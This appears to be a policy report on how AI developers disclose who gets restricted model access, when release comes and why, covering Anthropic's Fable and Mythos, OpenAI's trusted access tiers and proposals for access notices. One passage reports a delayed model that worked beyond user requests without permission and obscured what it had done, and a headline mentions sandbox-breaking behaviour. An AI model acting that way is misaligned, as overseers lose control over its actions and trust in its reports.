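# Transparency about restricted access to AI models: disclosing who gets access, when release will come, and why

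## Kinds of access restriction and what could be disclosed about them

An access restriction is a decision by an AI developer to withhold a model, or some of its abilities, from some or all people outside the company. In 2026 such restrictions became a normal part of how leading developers release their products. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both build systems that can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and both offer that ability in full only to customers they have vetted. The policy question is how much the companies should have to disclose about who gets access, when everyone else will, and why access is limited. Outsiders cannot check the companies' answers if they disclose too little, but disclosing too much may help attackers.

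### Models, safeguards and styles of access

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further and pass it on. Developers add safeguards to stop people misusing a model. Some are part of the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a classifier, which is another AI system that checks for signs of misuse and stops the main model from answering when it finds them.

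An access style is a way of using a model. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, list four: a chat window, a sampling API (a programming interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back), a fine-tuning API (which also lets the customer train a version of the model on its own data), and a download of the weights. The style affects the risk because someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to train away a refusal that a chat user would run into every time. Kembery and Reed call the overall pattern of who gets which style an access regime. For example, a developer might give the weights to a government institute, fine-tuning to trusted researchers, and a chat window to the public, all for the same model.

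Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add the aspect of the model on offer, which could be weights, code, training data or only outputs. A full description of access therefore names a group, a style and an aspect. Kembery et al. also warn that a user with access to one component can sometimes extract information about another.

Unlike the other kinds of access, letting people download a model can't be reversed. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* argued for "structured access" for this reason, when OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 was the standard example. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, lets people use and study it through an interface, and cuts off those who break the rules. If the model turns out to do serious harm, the developer can narrow its use or shut it off. Most of the restrictions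 that developers now apply depend on this arrangement, because a company can't block a topic or withdraw a model once other people have downloaded the weights.

General availability means release to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms, though the model may still have fees, usage limits and safeguards. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June 2026, the model came with blocks on whole subjects. Subscribers were to have it at no extra cost for two weeks and then pay by usage until the company had more computing capacity. This kind of rationing can annoy a customer as much as a safety block does, but anyone willing to pay could still use the model.

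### How developers restrict access

The mildest restriction is a public version with some subjects blocked. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November 2026. Its classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Blocked requests fall back to an older Claude model, which answers them instead.

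Releasing a model only to a chosen group goes further, because nobody else gets it. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised security work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the company planned to extend it to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. A scheme like this, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, is called a trusted access programme.

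A developer can also delay a release or decide not to release a model at all. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. By then, an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

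Withdrawal after release is rarer. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and posted a notice on its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* page. It did so under a US government order, so the case doesn't show how a developer would handle a voluntary withdrawal. Governments can also ask for limits before launch. That month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who was taking part. General release followed on 9 July, the date 9to5Mac had reported.

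These labels overlap. "At a government's request" identifies who wanted the restriction, while the other labels describe what outsiders lose. The GPT-5.6 preview, for example, was both a release to a chosen group and a delay of some weeks for everyone else.

Delay and non-release are harder to tell apart, since they look the same from outside until something ships. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* said the company had reportedly cancelled a release planned for as early as October, but guessed that a modified version would probably appear soon. The reasons were fairly clear. The model kept working past what a user had asked for, sometimes without permission, and it obscured what it had and hadn't done. But neither report gives a date or a condition for release, so readers can't tell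 whether the model was delayed or cancelled.

### Why one model comes in two versions

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, which Anthropic runs with different safeguards for different customers. In the June release, classifiers checked each request to Fable 5. If they flagged it as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told of the switch. Cyberdefenders with access to Mythos 5 used the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

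Developers do this because the subjects are dual-use. A request to find the flaw in a piece of server software can read the same whether it comes from the firm that maintains the software or from a thief. Since reading the request more carefully won't distinguish the two, and checking the customer sometimes will, the developer opens the subject only to customers it has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same account of the November models, explaining that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users, while organisations with a beneficial purpose can apply for Mythos.

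This also explains how quickly a restriction can loosen. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first model of this class to a limited group of defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version arrived less than three months later. The ability was no less dangerous by then, but according to Anthropic its safeguards had become robust enough.

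The two versions hardly differ for most work. More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. On one test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But Fable can fail completely in a blocked subject. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking in June, when the fallback was switched off and nobody was trying to get round the classifiers.

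The arrangement also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic admitted in June that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they were stricter than ideal. A description of what the public version withholds can go out of date within one release. Help Net Security reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing.

There can easily be more than two versions of a model. Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Customers on Claude's enterprise plan can also use the less restricted model, Mythos 5.2, inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, without joining the verification programme for security teams. The answer to "Who has access to Mythos 5.2?" therefore depends on which kind of access is meant.

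Anthropic also held back certain abilities during the training of the 5.2 models, including some that could speed up AI development. This is a different kind of limit, because the two versions share their weights and vetting a user cannot strengthen an ability that training left weak.

### Categories, timelines and reasons

A disclosure of categories states which kinds of user have access and which kinds may apply. To mean much, it must also state what form of access they get. It need not name anyone. Anthropic already does a version of this for Mythos 5.2, which it offers to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

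A disclosure of the timeline states when access will widen or what has to happen first. A condition can serve as well as a date. In its June announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic gave exact dates, 22 and 23 June, for the rationing of computing capacity, but wrote only "soon" for the wider trusted access programme. The vaguer wording is partly excusable, because a firm can decide when to start charging, whereas a safety date may depend on safeguards that nobody has finished building. But that is a reason to publish the condition instead of writing "soon".

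A disclosure of reasons, or risk justification, states what harm the developer fears and why the restriction is needed to prevent it. These reasons vary widely in how specific they are. According to Shao's (2026) summary in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, GPT-6 Cyber went to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. This explanation identifies the type of harm but gives little other detail. Anthropic was much more specific about its broad block on biology. It described a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and reported that they beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Gene therapies use this virus for delivery, but the worry was that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous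 virus.

A developer can disclose who gets access, when release will come, or why access is restricted without disclosing the other two, and even all three together can leave out important information. In its notice on GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed that access was limited to a small group of trusted partners, that it planned general availability in the coming weeks, and that it had restricted access at the government's request. It did not explain what the government was concerned about.

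Kembery and Reed proposed a fuller report for each access decision, covering the evaluations, the risks and benefits, the likely effects, and the circumstances that would have to hold for the decision to change. A shorter document would give the public the main points. They also proposed a grid with user groups down the side and access styles along the top, where each cell shows how strong the evidence is that the combination would be safe and useful. The grid is a good format for showing who gets access and how, but it has no place for when. Here, an access notice means a document that covers who has access, until when, and why.

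Publishing a model's test results is different from disclosing the restrictions on access to it. Developers publish test results in a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, even for models the public can't use. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* links to the system card and to an application form side by side. A hospital's head of security could read every score in such a card and still not know whether the hospital qualifies for access. The two overlap when developers explain why they restrict access, since a good reason usually rests on a test result.

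Giving researchers access also differs from publishing an access notice, because it lets outsiders examine the model rather than only read about it. Before the November release, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two other outside organisations tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An access notice would list testers like these as another category of user. Opening a model means letting people download its weights, so a developer could publish a very detailed access notice without making the model any more open.

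### Model H

A made-up case helps show what such a notice would have to contain. A developer has trained Model H, which is very good at finding flaws in software. It gives 60 organisations access to the model through a programming interface. Nobody outside the company has the weights, and everyone else still uses the developer's older public model.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, and 588 of those flaws were new. A list of such flaws is at least as valuable to someone who wants to break into the software as it is to whoever has to repair it.

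The developer of Model H could publish this statement: "Model H is available to selected partners. We have limited access for safety reasons and will expand it as soon as we can." This might be true, and it loosely covers who has access, when access will expand and why, but it would give a hospital whose application was refused nothing to act on or dispute. The developer could instead publish the names of all 60 organisations with access, the date on which each safeguard will be removed, and the type of flaw that Model H finds most easily. The hospital would then know where it stood, but anyone planning to attack it would have the same information.

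## The argument for disclosure and the objections to each premise

Both versions of the Model H statement take for granted that the developer owes outsiders some account of the restriction. Most businesses owe nobody an account of whom they serve, so the claim needs an argument. It has five premises:

1. Access to the strongest models gives a real advantage in security, in business and in the power of states.
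2. Whoever allocates that access therefore holds power over other people.
3. People outside the organisation should be able to judge how it uses that power.
4. They cannot judge it without knowing who has access, how long the restriction will last, and why it exists.
5. Disclosing these things does not cost more than it gains.

If all five premises hold, a developer that restricts a model should publish an access notice. Critics object to different parts of the argument. Some of the harshest accept nearly all of it but worry that a good notice would make a bad arrangement look respectable.

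### Premise 1: access gives a real advantage

The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, whose first partners were large US firms using the model Claude Mythos Preview. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used the public register of software flaws to compare these firms with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an average of about 36 more per firm per month. They fixed flaws as quickly as before, and the share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

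Access also affected people who didn't have it. Independent researchers earn a bounty for each valid flaw they report in other companies' software. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and moved to code that Mythos had not reached.

The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese companies publish flaws under different rules. The excluded firms also had AI tools of their own, so Mosk measured the advantage of the strongest model over weaker ones, which is the advantage premise 1 is about.

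One objection is that the advantage of early access doesn't last. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a later estimate of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. In June 2026, Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. If everyone will have the ability by next spring, a company that hands it out early won't hold that power for long.

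But the lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. AISI warned that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made.

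Half a year is also a long time in computer security. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the contest between a developer, defenders and attackers, and calculates that defenders should have had Mythos to themselves for about 168 days, roughly the length of the lag that supposedly makes access unimportant. In the model, this head start cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

The lag also recurs with each new model. By November 2026 the holders of Mythos Preview could move on to Mythos 5.2, so a firm without access stays several months behind for as long as the practice continues. The lag matters more when models improve quickly. *Model access for third parties* points out that developers used to keep new models in-house for a while without creating much of a gap, because each model was only slightly better than the last.

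Restricting a model also delays some groups longer than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that each group shut out of a model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, whether by theft, copying or buying a rival's product. The chance that a group has a substitute after *t* years is then 1 − e^(−λt). With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one after a year. If these assumed rates are even roughly right, restriction delays an ordinary hospital longer than a foreign intelligence service. Commey stresses that restriction can still be the better policy, because it also holds off casual criminals who have no other route.

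The evidence for premise 1 is much weaker for business in general. Fable and Mythos hardly differ outside the blocked subjects, so an accountancy firm loses very little by having only Fable. That would change if developers began to withhold whole models. On state power, Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control because it allocates a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, even though a private company imposed it.

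### Premise 2: allocating access is power over others

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which companies rarely do when they can go to another supplier. In 2023, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* had already predicted that very few people would have access to full models, and called the resulting difference in power unsustainable. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes the result as a "permissioned frontier", where working with the best models depends on the consent of a few people at a few companies. Since July 2026 the White House has also had a say in who gets access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

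One objection is that firms routinely choose their customers. Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that OpenAI cut off the coding company Cursor in November 2026 after SpaceX bought it, citing earlier breaches of contract. A company that loses one supplier can usually buy from another.

Refusing someone access gives a company power over them when they badly need the product and can't get it elsewhere. Both conditions hold for the strongest AI models for cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI each restrict theirs, and the alternative is a downloadable model released some months ago, which attackers can download too. Unlike someone refused a loan, a hospital without access also has to worry about what others will do with the model it couldn't get.

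Leicht's *Cut Off* contrasts AI with ordinary software, where one more licence costs the seller almost nothing. Each extra user of a frontier model takes up chips that somebody else could have used, so access is close to zero-sum. Developers therefore have an innocent reason to turn some people away, but their choice of whom to admit also matters more, because each place they give to one applicant comes at the expense of another.

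People outside the favoured countries and firms describe the arrangement in similar terms. Leicht writes that allied governments, American security start-ups and systems integrators looked through Anthropic's list of partners and found only a limited selection of US corporations. In Pakistan, Digital Rights Foundation published *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) in response to GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI life sciences model available only to "trusted" users. The foundation asked who defines a legitimate user, and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a US–China duopoly over closed models, with Europe and the Global South dependent on both.

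Some of these countries are looking elsewhere for AI models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, predicts that restrictions will push governments towards open-weight models and national projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. The Stimson Center says Chinese developers already supply many of the open models that poorer countries use. Nobody has measured how much restrictions have contributed to this shift so far.

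Anthropic has also relaxed the exclusion. On 2 June 2026 it extended Mythos Preview to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, though, as Mosk notes, it did not name them. A government outside the programme couldn't tell from this whether the new organisations included its own power companies or its neighbour's.

### Premise 3: outsiders should be able to judge it

A defender of the developers could accept premise 2 but object that plenty of private power goes unexamined. Konwinski answers that AI resembles railways, electricity and telecommunications, which reordered society around whoever controlled them. Governments commonly require companies in those industries to serve everyone on published terms. A duty to sell Mythos to everyone would defeat the purpose of restricting it, since access to the model, unlike access to a railway, could give someone a weapon. But the case for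 published terms still holds, because a company may have good grounds to refuse a customer and still owe the public an explanation of how it decides.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the study of online platforms. Companies that set rules for speech or opportunity exercise something close to public authority, without the elections and legislation that give public bodies theirs. Deciding who may use the best available tool to defend their networks seems to be another exercise of that kind of authority.

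A serious objection concerns who the outside judge would be. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic held out for two exceptions in a dispute about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was right to refuse should hesitate before making the company's decisions subject to the state, which is also a customer and wants access on its own terms.

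Premise 3 requires less than that, however, because the public can judge a decision without anyone gaining the power to overrule it. RUSI even argues that openness would help developers say no to Washington. Each developer now negotiates with the government alone, on terms that nobody else sees, and a shared published standard would give it more political weight when it wanted to refuse.

### Premise 4: judgement requires knowing who, until when and why

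Some people accuse developers of citing safety to hide commercial reasons for restricting access. This accusation is a good test of the three disclosures. If they are what outsiders need, they should help outsiders tell whether a restriction protects the public or the developer's revenue.

The charge is plausible. Axios observed that selective access keeps hacking tools away from criminals and also lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from them as they consider going public. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks the companies' safety views are largely sincere but sees a conflict of interest because cheaper open-weight rivals threaten their business. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) adds that the extra profit from a restricted tier lasts as long as the developer chooses not to release the model.

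Profit can distort a developer's decision even if the developer is honest. Commey writes a developer's aim as π − χJ, where π is its profit under a given release policy, J is the total harm that results, and χ is the share of that harm the developer itself bears. If χ is small, the developer leans towards the most profitable policy. It could describe a danger accurately and still keep a restriction in place for longer than the danger warranted.

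The record so far is mixed. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security. Participants would then pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received. A company interested only in immediate revenue would be unlikely to start by giving its product away, though one building a market might. Mosk's results also suggest that the ability was real, whatever one makes of the company's early claims about it.

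An access notice should help readers tell whether the real constraint is computing power or safety, provided its timeline states what would end the restriction. A restriction caused by a chip shortage ends when new data centres open, whereas one based on safety ends when a safeguard passes some test. If the developer names no condition, either reason remains possible.

Disclosing the categories of users with early access would help readers spot favouritism. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major enterprise customers in early access. This might be a favour to good clients, or it might be because the largest firms write the software everyone else runs. A category like "makers of widely used operating systems and browsers" lets readers judge whether each type of firm should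 be included, while "selected partners" is too vague for that.

The notice would help least with high prices. A small hospital could be eligible for access but unable to pay, and a statement of who gets access, when release will come and why would not show this. Premise 4 is therefore incomplete, and a notice would also need to give the price.

The stated reason matters most when one restriction serves both commercial and security purposes, as with distillation. Leicht argues that a developer cannot recover its research costs if a rival can copy each model within six months, while US politicians treat such copying as a national security issue. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users about every fallback except those triggered by the safeguard against distillation. Researchers objected, and the Stimson Center records that Anthropic apologised and made those fallbacks visible too, two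 days after the launch. The one safeguard Anthropic hid was the one that most directly protected its business. The company may have wanted to avoid alerting copiers, but outsiders could debate its motives only once they knew the policy existed.

### Can a notice legitimise a decision the firm should not make?

Outsiders can have information about a laboratory's decision and still be unable to hold it to account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses Mark Bovens's test, under which accountability requires information, debate and judgement. A notice supplies only the information. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call what a published record provides "answerability", and observe that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This objection does not refute premise 4, which is only that outsiders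 need the information, not that the information is enough.

The more damaging objection is that publishing good criteria could entrench the arrangement. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* notes that when platforms copied the forms of courts and constitutions, they could justify how they moderated content but not why they should hold that power. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about the written principles that Anthropic gives its models, arguing that careful work by a company is no substitute for democratic authorisation. Konwinski made a similar complaint about the distillation episode, objecting less to Anthropic's decision than to the fact that it "assumed the decision was theirs".

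Some critics of Glasswing apply this to access. A developer that announces it will allocate access to protect democracies has to decide which states count as democratic, what to do about an ally that is sliding towards autocracy, and how to answer a powerful autocracy that demands what its smaller neighbour has received. A more modest criterion such as "credible defenders" doesn't help much. An American company may take that to mean the firms that run infrastructure for American consumers, while a citizen of a middle-sized country might name their own government's cybersecurity agency. Even if a developer published its answers in full, it might still lack the standing to decide these questions.

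These critics want an external body to take over setting the criteria against which developers justify access decisions, and an independent regulator to oversee those decisions. The regulator would be democratically accountable or appointed by a body that is. No developer could decide alone who gets the most advanced abilities. AISI would have a right to examine the strongest models and could refer any of them to the regulator, which could block that model's public release until cyber defences had caught up.

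Anthropic has written that "an independent, third-party body" might be the ideal home for Glasswing's work in the medium term, though it was referring to the security projects and did not offer to give up the choice of who gets its models. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes that the industry build such a body without waiting for Congress. The body would be modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every US nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident. Free Systems thinks it would need expert assessors, penalties for staying out, participation by the whole industry, and outside backing. The Federal Trade Commission could provide that backing, since it can already act against companies that publicly adopt a code and then break it.

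Rivals would have to join a scheme that one of them started. OpenAI has already advertised its own programme as one that avoids "arbitrarily deciding who gets access", which Free Systems reads as a jab at Anthropic. Free Systems also concedes that a badly designed body could become a cartel, with newcomers begging incumbents for permission. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* considers an international version modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doubts that it could be created during an arms race. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) warns that public computing cooperatives move gatekeeping to whoever writes the allocation rules. The same would be true of a body that allocated access to models.

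It is hard to tell whether a notice delays such a body or prepares the way for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three levels, from publication to contract to law, and report that almost all of the fifty older oversight mechanisms they examined began as a single rule adopted by a single party. That is encouraging, but the list covers only mechanisms that grew, so it cannot show how many first steps led to nothing more. A stronger reason to start with disclosure is that any external body would need to know who has access, until when and why before it could rule on anything. RUSI, which accepts that standards bodies are slow, wants minimum disclosure rules now and formal standards afterwards.

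### Premise 5: disclosure does not cost more than it gains

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule to limit what a developer loses by disclosing. The company would publish a summary of each major decision and say why it left anything out and for how long. It could keep the contents of a record secret, but never the fact that the record exists. They expect the loss to be small because the record describes how the company makes decisions, not what its models can do.

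A developer can mostly stay on the safe side of that line when it discloses who has access and until when, although a list of names would also show attackers which organisations hold the model. Justifying the restriction by its risks crosses that line, because the developer has to say something about the dangerous ability itself.

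## Publishing which groups of users get access

A developer that agrees to disclose who has access to a restricted model still has to decide what to publish. It has five options, and it can publish any one of them without the others:

- the categories of user that may apply, such as hospitals or browser makers
- the criteria that an applicant in each category has to meet
- the number of users it has admitted
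- their names
- what each tier of access lets a user do

A hospital deciding whether to apply for access needs the categories of eligible users and the criteria for approval. A journalist who suspects a developer of favouring its biggest customers needs the number of users with access and, if possible, their names. An attacker learns almost nothing from a list of categories, a little from exact criteria, and quite a lot from a list of names.

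### How to sort users into groups

In 2024 OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding who was trusted. Kembery and Reed thought this was typical, and wanted each developer to add a Responsible Access Policy to its safety framework. The developer would test what a model can do under each access style, assess the risk that each category of user poses, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

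The results would go into the grid of user groups and access styles. Its rows are governments and AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. For each cell, the developer would estimate the group's skill, time and money, and what the group could get out of the model through that style of access. It would then rate the cell as safe and useful, in need of more research, or possibly more harmful than beneficial. Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest giving the group an interface for a while and closely monitoring how they use it.

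Kembery and Reed also wanted the documents to come in three lengths: a long policy for use inside the company, a medium summary online, and a short memo for government officials. Terms like "research organisation" would need definitions precise enough for an outside watchdog to tell when a company broke its own policy. They saw a risk in their own proposal, since a policy that a company publishes but doesn't follow could weaken the case for legislation without making access safer.

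The grid's columns are out of date, because none of the programmes described below offers weights to download and users differ mostly in which safeguards the developer lifts for them. OpenAI publishes something close to an updated grid for Daybreak, its security programme. It lists models down the side and three levels of user along the top (standard, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red). Each cell reads "standard safeguards", "reduced refusals" or "no access", so a customer can see exactly what approval would change. But the original grid was meant to present evidence, and OpenAI gives none for any cell.

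*Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes "differential access", which means shaping access so that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. It has three approaches, depending on how dangerous the ability is. Under Promote Access, for low-risk abilities, a developer opens the tool widely and encourages important defenders to adopt it. Under Manage Access, for medium-risk abilities, the developer controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority. Under Deny by Default, for the most dangerous abilities, only select defenders get the tool, so that they can prepare for when attackers have something similar.

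IAPS classifies defenders by maturity and role. Roughly, maturity is how well an organisation can run a powerful security tool, and role is how much depends on the organisation staying secure. A large bank scores well on both. A rural hospital or a water company matters a great deal to the people it serves but may have one person doing security. The hospital would get access from a developer that ranks by role but not from one that ranks by maturity. It therefore learns little from the category "critical infrastructure operators" unless the developer also publishes which quality it puts first.

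*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone could use the first, the second would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could use the third. An independent body, rather than the developer, would certify which tier a system belongs to, based on the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field, and intended use and safety record. This may help with deciding which models to restrict, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether a hospital or a bank should get access, because Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber would both be in the top tier, where the only requirement is "vetted organizations and purposes".

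### What the companies publish

For Project Glasswing, Anthropic published the number of partners and a broad reason for choosing them. The programme began in April with roughly 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the organisations added in June by industry, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were mostly missing from the first group. The partners had in common that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who the partners are.

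Anthropic explains in detail how to join its Cyber Verification Program but does not publish how many applicants it has admitted. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers introduced on 6 October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a flaw is real, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits, and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 approved users each. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as flight software, power grids and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users each. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions, and it sets no target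 for Specialized Access.

Anthropic only briefly announced the corresponding scheme for biologists, now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had developed the scheme with the US government and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Help Net Security reported that by November organisations could apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2.

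OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the pilot in February, when researchers who wanted the more permissive models could only express interest in an invite-only programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that Trusted Access for Cyber was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, eight of them banks or investment firms, along with four recipients of security grants and two government testers, CAISI and AISI. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and changed its tiers to Blue and Red.

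OpenAI first released GPT-Rosalind in April, to enterprise customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among these customers. In an update on 11 September, OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the model now has two tiers. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and analysing data, and Research gives frontier biologists newer models and different safeguards.

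| Programme | Categories | Criteria | Number admitted | Names | What users may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Makers and maintainers of critical software, by industry | One broad test: an attack could be catastrophic | About 50, then about 150 more | Some of the first group, none of the second | Find and fix flaws in their own code |
| Cyber Verification Program | Individuals and organisations, by type of security work | Detailed evidence for each tier | None given, only caps on users per organisation | None from Anthropic; some members announce themselves | Listed by tier, with activities banned in all tiers |
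| Life Sciences Verification Program | Scientists and life-science organisations | A beneficial purpose | None at the announcement, before enrolment opened | None at the announcement | Use Mythos for advanced biology |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | Individuals, companies and governments for Blue; organisations for Red | Four general factors | "Thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, in April | 17 companies, four grant recipients and two government testers, in April | Listed by tier and by model |
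| GPT-Rosalind | Business and enterprise customers; US university labs | Three principles, explained on the application form | None given | Four customers | Listed for two tiers |

The companies are best at describing what a tier allows. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared responses to the same requests at different access levels, so that even readers with no security training can see what each level adds. When asked to build a working exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, and the version for verified defenders wrote it. When asked to try the exploit on a live server, the verified version also refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was no more skilled than GPT-5.5 and was mostly more permissive.

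A list of tiers can still leave out people who benefit from a model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower when the user only receives a patch or an alert. The Cyber Verification Program therefore treats outside customers separately. A security firm may apply to run the model and give its clients finished reports, or to build a defensive product whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

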